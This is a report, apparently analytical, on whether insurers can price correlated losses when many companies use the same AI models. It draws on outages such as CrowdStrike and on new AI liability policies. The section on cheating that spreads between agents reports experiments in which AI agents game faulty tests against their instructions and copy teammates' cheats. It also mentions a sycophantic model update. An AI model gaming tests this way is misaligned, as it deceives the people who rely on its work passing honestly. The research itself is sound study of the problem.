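For an insurer, though, hard cases can cause correlated losses if they reach many deployers at once. If one accountant's client asks a difficult tax question in March and another's asks a different one in August, any resulting claims are unrelated. But if a government changes its tax rules overnight, every model trained on the old rules may give outdated answers the next morning. Zinner's adjustment would probably classify questions about the new rules as hard and remove them from the correlation. The result is therefore good evidence against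 a large hidden similarity between models, but weaker evidence that losses would be independent.

Zinner also tested a newer panel of ten models and found a small dependence between different model families even after the adjustment (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093). When Zinner grouped the models by how they failed, the groups had almost no relation to who had made the models. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found at least a small effect of having the same developer. Zinner's study comes from a small research site, and the published files are not detailed enough to repeat every analysis. Still, both studies suggest that the number of providers in a portfolio is a poor guide to how diversified it is.

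A stress test in the same study looks more like the common shock in the worked example. Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions, which made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent. Zinner does not claim that such conflicts are common in real use. But two models that look nearly independent on ordinary questions may still fail together under unusual conditions, and those conditions determine the tail of the loss distribution.

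In the three-provider example, diversification stopped helping once a weakness common to all the models caused more than half of each provider's 1% yearly chance of a shock. These experiments can't show whether the true share is above or below half, because they measure routine errors on exam questions. Models make thousands of those errors in a single test, and a shock of that size may not have happened yet.

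### What Zurich and St. Gallen found

The insurer Zurich raised the same problem in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a joint report with the University of St. Gallen published in late November 2026. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the report's two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. Concentration is much the same as the single point of failure that Trout and colleagues describe. Correlation, which is close to their shared weakness, means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic. The correlation may come to light only when similar complaints, claims or lawsuits appear at unrelated companies.

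The report's evidence is 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. As Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out, the researchers did not measure how often AI systems fail together or what those failures cost. The report therefore adds little to the experimental evidence that failures are correlated, and is more useful as a record of what people at a large insurer worry about.

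From the interviews, the researchers built a framework with four zones, based on how well people understand a risk and how widely losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing policies can in principle cover;
- losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once;
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable;
- systemic losses whose causes and scale can hardly be determined in advance.

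A risk can move between zones as more companies adopt AI or as controls improve. The framework includes no failure probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), so an insurer could use it to sort risks but not to calculate a premium.

According to *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), an article on the financial news site finews, the report's message on pricing is mostly that the job is getting harder. The report lists rising premiums, lower policy limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. These signs reflect what insurers believe, and they can mislead in both directions. Premiums may rise because reinsurance has become more expensive for unrelated reasons. They may also stay low while the risk grows, as they did in the worked example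 when the shock was slightly too rare to affect the 1-in-200-year loss. The report suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of especially large systemic losses.

Unclear liability is a separate obstacle from correlation. According to *How to navigate a safe AI transformation*, a page on the insurer Zurich's website, risks must be understood and attributable to be insurable. If three models from three providers give the same bad advice, each deployer may have to work out whether the fault lies with its provider, the public data behind all three models or its own instructions. That takes time and incurs legal fees even if the final claims are small.

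### Cheating that spreads between agents

Systems can also come to share a fault after deployment, because one copies another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents and six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the test, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass it, which its instructions forbade. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

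When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

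To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one agent was assigned to cheat in every round and 64 to submit correct code. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after agents first copied the cheat, 30% were cheating if the honest agents kept quiet, but 12% if they posted warnings about the faulty test.

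The networks all ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and the tasks were all programming problems. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that a mixture of models could slow the spread, since some would stop the fault instead of passing it on. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. An insurer that gave a discount for using a particular provider might therefore have to revise the discount with every new model.

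The experiments also took place inside teams, and most of the effect would probably stay there. If cheating spreads among 256 agents at one software company, the insurer may face one large claim for defective software, up to the limit of one policy. To cause claims on many policies, the fault would have to pass between companies, for example through public code that other companies' agents read and reuse. Vaid did not test spread between companies. The more immediate lesson for insurers is that testing one agent on its own can miss the risk. An insurer that did this before selling a policy would have seen a 7% cheating rate, not the 94% that appeared once the agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

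### From shared errors to shared claims

Models can make perfectly correlated errors without causing equally large insurance claims. Suppose several models all give the wrong deadline for appealing a tax decision. A law firm's staff catch the error within a minute because they look up every deadline in an official database. An accounting app sends the wrong date to thousands of customers, some of whom miss the deadline and sue. A bank repeats the error, but its contract limits what customers can recover. A translation company's system is never asked about tax. Of the four businesses, only the app's maker is likely to make a large claim.

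The experiments compare models on identical questions, but an insurer adds up losses over a year in which its customers mostly ask different ones. Even two deployers that use the same model can therefore have unrelated claims. If one uses it to summarise leases and the other to answer questions about lost luggage, an ordinary error in one task has no bearing on the other.

In the worked example, half of the 1,000 deployers had a claim in a shock year. If half of them instead got a harmful output, but their staff or software caught 80% of these before they caused an insured loss, the insurer would have about 100 claims instead of 500. If each deployer's average chance of a claim stays at 2% a year, the 1-in-200-year loss falls from $2.5 billion to $500 million, and the premium from $340,000 to $140,000. The correlation between two deployers' claims falls from 0.12 to about 0.003, because it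 depends on the square of the gap between the claim rates in shock years and normal years.

This assumes that the checks fail independently. If half the deployers check their model with a second model that has the same flaw, and therefore catch nothing, claims in a shock year rise to about 300 and the premium rises to $240,000.

There is some evidence that a model checking another model's answers could miss mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models all gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model from Alibaba accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama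 model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Human reviewers probably vary more, but a fluent wrong answer that convinces one of them may well convince others.

Claims can also be more correlated than the errors behind them. If one rejected applicant wins a case about a hiring model, lawyers will look for other employers that use similar software. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier, so errors scattered over several years can cause large losses for the insurer in a single year.

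According to Asia Insurance Review, a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla argues that insurers cannot control AI risk by spreading their policies across industries and regions, as they do for property, because organisations in different sectors may run functionally identical systems. The report is right that these organisations can share a model's errors, but its argument seems too strong for insurance claims, because hospitals, retailers and law firms use models for different tasks and check the results differently. Spreading policies across industries therefore gives some protection, although an insurer might do better to look directly at each customer's tasks and checks.

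### Measuring the link

An insurer wants to know how much a claim at one company raises the chance of a claim at another in the same year. In the worked example, that chance rose from 2% to about 14% when both companies used the same model. An insurer would need separate real figures for pairs of companies that use the same model, different models from one provider, and models from different providers. It would also need to separate pairs with similar tasks from pairs with dissimilar ones.

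Insurers would need a record of which model and version each policyholder was using on a given date, what it was doing and who checked the output. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends that companies keep an inventory of the models, versions, data sources and tools in each critical workflow, and require providers by contract to give notice of model changes. Insurers would also need to know about errors that someone caught in time. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a year with few losses was due to accurate models or to reviewers who caught the models' mistakes.

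The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because many losses fall under cyber, directors' liability and other liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). To count these losses, claims handlers would have to record whether AI was involved, and which model, under every type of policy.

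An insurer with records of each policyholder's model version, errors and claims could use routine model updates as small experiments. When a provider releases a new version, some customers switch immediately and others wait. If errors and claims rise together among those who switched but stay level among the rest, the difference is an estimate of how strongly a change in the model affects many policyholders at once. Updates happen often, so the insurer would not have to wait for a catastrophe to make this estimate, though the effects of small faults may be a poor guide to the effects of large ones.

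Insurers could also test their customers' complete systems, including filters and staff. If an insurer sent the same misleading document to 100 deployers whose models all misread it, and the error got past the checks at 20 of them, the pass-through rate would be 20%, the figure assumed in the calculation above. Repeating the test with other documents would show whether the same 20 companies fail each time. These tests would help the insurer estimate how many companies would claim after a shock, but it would still have to guess how often shocks occur.

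## Outages and faulty updates in shared software

Insurers have no record of a large shock from a foundation model, but shared software has several times failed at thousands of companies on the same day. Those failures provide rough real values for how many customers a shared fault hits and how much of the damage insurers pay for, both of which were invented in the worked example.

### The CrowdStrike update

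CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The company often sends Falcon small updates that describe new methods of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed 8.5 million computers. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

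According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update that crashed Windows computers on July 19 used a format with 21 fields, but the Falcon program on those computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch dated from February. CrowdStrike's tests and its first several updates did not expose it because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon did not have to read a 21st value. The July 19 update required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist. The automatic check before release was also designed for 21 values and let the file through, and CrowdStrike did not try the file on a small group of customers first.

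An insurer reviewing Falcon's record in June 2024 would therefore have seen months of normal operation with the fault already in place.

CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download it, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by July 29.

### What it cost

The most quoted estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix monitors cloud services and arranges insurance against their failure. Its estimate covers direct losses at 124 of the 500 largest US companies and excludes Microsoft, all smaller companies and any knock-on losses. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* repeats Parametrix's breakdown by industry, in which healthcare companies lost the most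 ($1.94 billion), followed by banks ($1.15 billion) and airlines ($0.86 billion).

Parametrix's loss estimates for the CrowdStrike outage come from a model and may be quite inaccurate. Claims Journal's *Billions in Damages From CrowdStrike Outage to Go Uninsured* (2024) reports that Delta's chief executive put that airline's cost at $500 million, more than half of Parametrix's total for all six airlines on its list. Guidewire, another modelling firm, put the economic loss from the outage at only $1 billion to $3 billion.

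Estimates of the insured loss agree better:

| Source of estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Coalition, a cyber insurer | $270 million to $960 million |
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling firm | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Parametrix (Fortune 500 only) | $540 million to $1.08 billion |

All four date from the first weeks after the crash, and none is a count of claims paid. Carrier Management (2024) quoted the rating agency Moody's as warning that the final figure would take a long time because cyber policies have no standard wording. A year later, *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* in Insurance Insider US reported that people in the industry said the financial impact had been negligible.

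Even CyberCube's upper figure is only about 10% of the $15 billion that cyber insurers collect in premiums each year. In the worked example, a shock cost more than seven times a year's premiums, even at the higher price of $340,000 per policy. The results differ mainly because of the share of policyholders affected. The example's insurer had sold policies only to users of one model, but the CrowdStrike crash affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024).

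Among Falcon's own users, the share disrupted was much closer to the example's assumption that half of deployers claim. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, and the crash disrupted about 25% of the Fortune 500. If all the disrupted companies were customers, the crash disrupted roughly four in ten customers. Some may have been disrupted through a supplier instead, and not every disrupted company had an insured loss. The CrowdStrike crash is therefore reassuring about faults in products that few policyholders use, but less so about foundation models if three providers do account for most deployments.

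### Why insurers paid only a fraction

Parametrix assumed that insurers would pay 10% to 20% of the loss. It based that range on studies of earlier events, not on CrowdStrike claims, but a low share is easy to explain.

Business interruption cover, which replaces income a company loses while it cannot operate, usually starts only after a waiting period. Guy Carpenter gives a typical range of 4 to 12 hours, and CyberCube gives 8 to 12. Many companies had their computers running again before the waiting period ended.

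Cyber policies were also poorly suited to this kind of accident. They were developed around attacks, and many cover an accidental "system failure" only as an extra, often with its own lower limit. There were also no ransoms to pay, stolen records to report or corrupted data to restore, which are large parts of the cost of an attack.

Large companies tend to keep the first part of any loss and buy insurance with limits that are low compared with what an outage can cost them. The CrowdStrike outage cost the average affected Fortune 500 company $44 million, and the average airline $143 million, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Many other businesses have no cyber insurance. Araullo (2026), in *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*, cites a long-standing Geneva Association estimate that barely a tenth of cyber risk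 is insured.

CrowdStrike covered little of the remainder. It gave its customers credits worth about $60 million, roughly 1% of Parametrix's estimate, and the companies that used the software bore most of the loss themselves.

The 10% to 20% share does not apply to longer outages, because insurers pay only for losses after a waiting period. If a company loses $1 million an hour and has a 10-hour waiting period, its insurer pays nothing for a 9-hour outage, $2 million for a 12-hour outage and $14 million for a 24-hour outage, up to the policy limit. Between 12 and 24 hours, the company's loss doubles but the insurer's grows sevenfold. Insurers fared well in July 2024 largely because most companies recovered quickly. The insurer Beazley left its profit forecast unchanged despite a possible loss of $80 million to $120 million, but a commentator quoted in PYMNTS's *Cyber Insurers Escape Impact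 of CrowdStrike Outage* thought that the outcome could have been different if the disruption had lasted longer.

### The cloud outages of late 2025

Three large outages followed within a month in autumn 2025. None was an attack.

On October 19 and 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had problems in its Northern Virginia data centres for about 14 and a half hours. Two automated systems had tried to update the same internet address records at the same time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that errors lasted just under three hours in a widely used database and more than eight and a half hours in another service, where connections failed. Whether a customer's disruption outlasted an eight-hour insurance waiting period therefore depended on which services the customer used.

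CyberCube estimated the insured loss from the Amazon cloud outage at between $38 million and $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported that the likely figure was about $40 million. That is less than $600 for each of the more than 70,000 organisations affected. The loss was low partly because service recovered quickly, and CyberCube also expected that Amazon might reimburse some customers. Strict policy terms had little to do with it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*, insurers were competing hard for cyber business, and their policies contained few restrictions on systemic events.

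On October 29, an accidental configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that delivers websites and applications to users. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that Microsoft's controls for catching such mistakes reportedly failed because of a software bug.

On November 18, Cloudflare's network failed. The network sits between about 20% of the world's websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. A database change doubled the size of a settings file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The company's systems sent the file to every machine on the network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Most traffic returned after about three hours, and everything worked again in less than six.

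*Cloudflare’s Outage*, by the research firm Forrester, put the loss at more than $250 million. Most of that was lost sales by merchants on the shopping platform Shopify, which Forrester thought could total as much as $170 million. Forrester multiplied revenue per minute by minutes of downtime, which probably overstates the loss because some shoppers will have returned to buy later.

Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, gave a far larger figure of $5 billion to $15 billion for the cost of a November 2025 outage at an unnamed technology provider, citing "industry assessments". The provider is almost certainly Cloudflare, since the AWS and Azure outages happened in October. The same range appears in merginit's *Incident Report* (2025), an anonymous blog post about the Cloudflare outage, but as the loss per hour and without a source. The entire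 world economy produces only about $13 billion an hour. Rosanes adds that the reinsurer Munich Re cited the outage as evidence of systemic exposure, but Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) discusses dependence on networks like Cloudflare's without giving any such figure. The original estimate seems to have no identified author or method, so it is not a sound basis for estimating the size of AI losses. Forrester's number is rough, but readers can see how Forrester calculated it.

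These events are also weak evidence about the most extreme losses. CyberCube expected a loss on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage every two to six years, so it was closer to what insurers see in a bad year than to a catastrophe. Guy Carpenter calls such events "Kitty Cats" and counted five in cyber insurance between May 2023 and August 2024. Each did little harm to insurers, but Guy Carpenter estimated that several in the same contract year could together cost more than 10% of premiums.

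### Failures at model providers

The Cloudflare outage interrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT and reportedly Anthropic's Claude on the same morning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). An insurer that had divided its customers between the two providers would still have had some customers of each offline, because of a failure at a company that builds neither model.

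OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model too flattering, but the service kept running and its answers were fluent. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release, and that a trial with a small share of users had looked positive. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since they missed the field that caused the crashes. CrowdStrike's customers knew about the problem as soon as their computers crashed, but OpenAI's users had to notice that the model had become too agreeable, which is hard to do when it is agreeing with them.

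Neither event is known to have produced a cluster of insurance claims. Waiting periods are enough to explain this for the outage. The flattery lasted only about a week, and a user who made a bad decision after too much encouragement would have trouble tracing it to one version of a model. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame on conversations with GPT-4o, but those suits concern one company's liability and are not confined to that week.

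The lack of a known cluster is weak evidence that there were no losses. This is because most insured AI risk is "silent coverage" under older policies that neither name nor exclude AI, according to Trout and colleagues. If twenty professional firms made claims over bad advice from the same model, their insurers could easily record them as twenty unrelated mistakes.

### Errors that nobody notices

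During its outage, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the same bad file caused different failures in each. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that websites on the new version showed error pages. Websites on the old version seemed to work, but the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks an obvious bot, so any site that blocked bots would have turned away real visitors.

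An automated test detected the failure within minutes, and engineers replaced the file about three hours later, which fixed both problems. If every customer had been on the old version, no wave of error pages would have prompted the search, and the wrong scores might well have lasted longer.

Events that cause the same economic loss can cost insurers very different amounts. Suppose 1,000 deployers share a model, and an outage of four and a half hours costs each of them $20,000 an hour. The total loss is $90 million, but insurers pay none of it if the policies have an eight-hour waiting period.

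Suppose the model keeps running but gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. Each deployer gives 200 answers a day, and each wrong one costs $2,500 in compensation, so each deployer loses $500 a day on average. After 180 days, their combined loss is again $90 million. Liability cover normally has no waiting period, so if each deployer pays the first $10,000 of its losses from the whole series of errors, insurers owe the other $80 million.

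If someone had spotted the fault within a week, each deployer would have lost $3,500 and insurers would have paid nothing. Insurers start to pay on about the twentieth day, and each day the fault goes unnoticed after that costs them $500,000.

Policy wording can change this result. If the deployer must pay the first $10,000 of each error, insurers owe nothing however long the fault lasts, because no single error costs that much. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider stating which common factor makes several losses count as one. For a shared model fault, that factor could be the model version, the type of error or the deployer's decision to use the model, and each would group the claims differently.

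### Backups, different models and quick fixes

Backup providers and the variety of models at each provider reduce the risk of correlated losses, and a provider can correct a faulty model for everyone within hours. The software failures show how each of these defences might be inadequate.

A backup has to be independent of whatever has failed. A ChatGPT user who turned to Claude during the Cloudflare outage could have found it offline too. Business software often reaches the models by a different route from the public apps, however, so some deployers may have noticed nothing. Some Cloudflare customers routed around the outage, but many could not, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and those that did lost the protection that normally blocked attackers. Similarly, a deployer that switches models in a hurry may leave behind filters and instructions it had tuned to the old one.

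The 93 cybersecurity specialists surveyed for CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* did not consider using several cloud providers an effective defence, because they thought moving a service during an outage was unfeasible. They preferred to run it in several regions of the same cloud, which would have helped against the AWS failure in Virginia. Their view is probably too pessimistic for AI, since moving a company's databases to another cloud is a huge job, while many AI applications only need to send the same text to a different model. The replacement provider would still need enough spare computing power to take on its rival's customers all at once.

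Diversity among systems limited the damage in the CrowdStrike case. The faulty file crashed only Windows computers, so software companies, which mostly run their cloud services on Linux, were only lightly affected. About 700 of the 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors reported interruptions that day, compared with around 300 on a normal working day and more than 1,000 in some earlier outages. But both versions of Cloudflare's software failed because they read the same file. If a provider's model families share training data or a safety filter, a fault in the shared data or filter could similarly affect all of them.

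A faulty update to a hosted model such as GPT-4o is easier to fix quickly than CrowdStrike's was. The provider can restore the old version for every user on its own computers, so nobody has to repair users' machines in person. However, restoring the model doesn't correct the loan decisions or tax returns it has already got wrong. In the liability example, a fix on day 180 stops the loss from growing, but insurers still owe the $80 million.

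Automatic updates deliver fixes quickly, but they can also deliver faults. Security companies use them because attackers move fast, and slower updates would leave customers exposed for longer. CyberCube concludes that a customer that updates automatically may deserve a lower charge for everyday losses and a higher one for catastrophes. The same is probably true of a deployer that always uses a provider's latest model. A deployer that stays on a fixed version avoids bad updates but waits longer for repairs to that version.

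CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after its crash. Sixteen months later, Cloudflare sent an oversized file to its whole network within minutes. It has since built a system that releases such files gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks. This should work well against crashes, which show up on the first few machines. But a model that gives slightly worse tax advice would pass through every stage unless someone checked its answers. Even with checking, if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a trial of 500 answers would miss the fault about 60% of the time.

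## Policies written for AI errors

Some insurers now sell policies that pay when an AI system gives wrong answers. These policies are called affirmative coverage because they expressly name the AI losses they cover. The best-known products come from the German reinsurer Munich Re and three young companies: Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo. All four cover mistakes at a single customer, but it is much less clear what they would pay if a shared model failed at many customers at once.

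### What triggers a payment

Munich Re sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud detection model, and now calls its range of AI cover aiSure. A company that sells an AI tool can promise its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays the compensation if the tool falls short. In one example from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vendor promises that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the payout equals the loss from any fraud the model misses. Companies that use AI tools can also insure their own losses, such as a carmaker's losses when its inspection system starts to pass too many defective cars. Both kinds of cover pay out even if no one is legally liable. A separate version covers lawsuits, for instance over a hiring model that discriminates.

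Before setting a price, Munich Re examines how the developer built the model and uses past results to estimate how often it will underperform. The insurer Mosaic, which sells a version of aiSure, told the Bermuda newspaper The Royal Gazette that it sets a separate performance threshold for each customer. A threshold suits tasks with countable errors, such as fraud detection, where missed frauds eventually turn up in the accounts. It would be harder to agree on one for poor legal advice.

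The other three companies sell liability cover, which pays when an AI system harms someone else and that person makes a claim. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes the trigger as the AI failing to perform as intended, which is very broad.

Insurers generally keep their contracts private, so the closest thing to a published contract is a list of covered losses that Armilla AI (2026) released when it expanded the policy in January. The "AI Model Error Liability" category covers "third-party financial loss resulting from hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". (Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the model doesn't.) The list also includes defamation, wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data that don't involve a hack, damage to other people's property and some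 regulatory fines.

AIUC ties its cover to a safety standard. Fortune (2025) reported that auditors try to make a customer's agent hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price depends on how safe the agent proves to be. Fortune's examples of insurable failures are a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. In February 2026 AIUC insured ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, against data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The title's claim that the policy was the first is doubtful, since Armilla's January list already included failures by agents.

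Testudo's cover is narrower. It pays legal costs and damages when third parties make claims over the output of a company's generative AI, according to Atrium, one of the insurers backing it. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026), a reporter at S&P Global Market Intelligence, that the company can give a quote within an hour from a few facts about the customer's business, its AI application and its model provider. So Testudo, at least, asks for the information an insurer needs to map its accumulation risk.

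Testudo and Armilla are coverholders at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. A coverholder sells policies on behalf of those insurers, which pay the claims. Armilla names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among its backers in *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*. AIUC also relies on established insurers.

| Policy | Who can buy it | Highest published limit | Who carries the risk | Source of the limit |
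|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | AI vendors and deployers | 15 million euros or dollars, in Mosaic's version | Munich Re, with Mosaic underwriting its own version | The Royal Gazette |
| Armilla | AI vendors and deployers | $25 million in total per company | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex | Armilla AI |
| AIUC | AI vendors and their customers | $50 million | Established insurers | Leung and colleagues |
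| Testudo | Companies that use generative AI | $9.25 million per company | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | Atrium |

Some of these products leave outages to other policies. Under Mosaic's version of aiSure, cyber and technology liability policies are expected to cover them, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines an Armilla policy with a Chaucer cyber and technology policy that has a $10 million cyber limit. Rules agreed in advance divide each loss between the two policies, and outages go to Chaucer's, according to Araullo (2026) in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Customers without such rules may have to argue after a loss about which policy pays. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL named an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four AI loss scenarios but did not state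 which policy would pay, as Hinton (2026) pointed out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

Standalone AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, with limits from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. If the most expensive policies have the $50 million limits, their premiums are less than 2% of the limit. In the worked example, the premium was about 2% of the limit without a common shock and 7% with one. The comparison is rough because real claims will often be smaller than the limit, which lowers the fair price, but there is little sign that insurers are charging much for the risk of a shared failure.

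### Cover for 55 threats

Leung and colleagues mapped the wider market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 offer AI cover, six are older kinds of policy that may cover AI losses without naming AI, and six are exclusions. Three people separately coded all 1,430 combinations as covered, unclear, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to help find sources, settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code if doubt remained.

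There was no public position on about two thirds of the combinations. Leung and colleagues coded 243 of the other 461 as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded. They counted AIUC as covering 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re's aiSure 12. These counts don't measure how good each policy is, because a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" can count as cover for many threats, while a promise to pay when a model misses a measured target counts for only a few.

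Hallucination and model drift both met all six insurability criteria. Foundation model concentration failed three, and none of the products covered losses that accumulate across insurers' portfolios.

Leung and colleagues separately coded a compromised foundation model as covered by both Armilla and AIUC. If an attacker tampered with a popular model, each affected customer could try to claim under its own policy. The insurers would then pay for the concentrated loss one policy at a time, even though none of them had offered to cover it.

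Munich Re's *aiSure™* product page calls AI errors "systematic", because a model keeps making the same mistake until somebody finds and corrects it. This is another reason to doubt that hallucinations are independent.

The study's main weakness is that it codes public marketing, so a product page that mentioned hallucination counted as cover whatever the contract said. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. They also had no claims data, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability cover for less than two years. Some threats overlap heavily, so the totals partly depend on how finely the study divides them.

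In a companion paper, Leung and three colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Advertised cover had little to do with how often incidents were reported. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be more common than this suggests, because a model that slowly gets worse at approving loans is unlikely to make the news.

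The map dates from May 2026 and is already somewhat out of date. McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026) reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar move by Beazley. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* mentions critics in the industry who call the warnings about AI agents overblown and part of a campaign to sell policies. AIUC's co-founder replied that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has measured and managed the risk, which could be true even if the critics are right.

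### Are shared models really unlike hurricanes?

The two differences Leung and colleagues see between foundation model concentration and hurricane risk are less clear than they seem. They argue that the risks differ in kind because a hurricane comes from outside the insured group and has a measurable strength.

A bad model update is as external to a deployer as a storm, because the deployer didn't cause it and couldn't have stopped it. Leung and colleagues rely on this themselves when they find that concentration creates little moral hazard. They also group power-grid failures with hurricanes, although a grid can fail because of a fault in equipment all its customers share.

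Failures at a model provider can also be measured, at least in part, by the length of an outage or by a faulty model's error rate multiplied by the number of answers it gave before the repair. Mosaic's version of aiSure already bases payments on measured performance. But insurers lack evidence of how such measures relate to insured losses. Staff at one company may catch an error that costs another company millions. Wind speed is also an imperfect guide to losses, since a strong house can survive a storm that flattens a weak one, but insurers have learned from the claims after many storms how much damage to expect.

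Two other differences from hurricane risk matter more. Insurers have no claims data from a large failure of a shared model, and the models change so often that old data would soon lose much of its value. Reinsurers can spread hurricane risk over many coasts, but they can't spread the risk of model failure that way when the three main providers share some weaknesses.

These are differences of degree, so the case for calling shared models a new kind of risk is weaker than Leung and colleagues suggest. Their practical conclusion still holds for now, because insurers have no claims history to price from and only three main models across which to spread their exposure.

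### How the policies limit a shared loss

Most of these policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which cap the loss on each policy but not the total loss across policies. If a group of insurers sold 200 policies with $25 million limits, and a shared fault produced full claims on half of them, the group would owe $2.5 billion.

Dividing each policy among several insurers reduces the loss to each, but less so if the same insurers share many of the policies. Chaucer backs Armilla's policy and also sells the cyber policy in Vanguard AI. If an incident began with wrong answers and ended in an outage, Chaucer could have to pay claims under both.

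Munich Re's performance guarantees have more protections. Leung and colleagues found from public descriptions that aiSure has a limit for each guarantee, a premium that rises with use, and regular reports that can reveal a cluster of failures early.

For example, suppose a vendor sells an AI document reader to 200 firms, and each firm uses it on 100,000 documents a year. The vendor guarantees that no more than 2% of the documents in any month will contain an error. It pays $10 for each error above that level, up to $100,000 a year per firm. An insurer covers what the vendor owes, up to $15 million.

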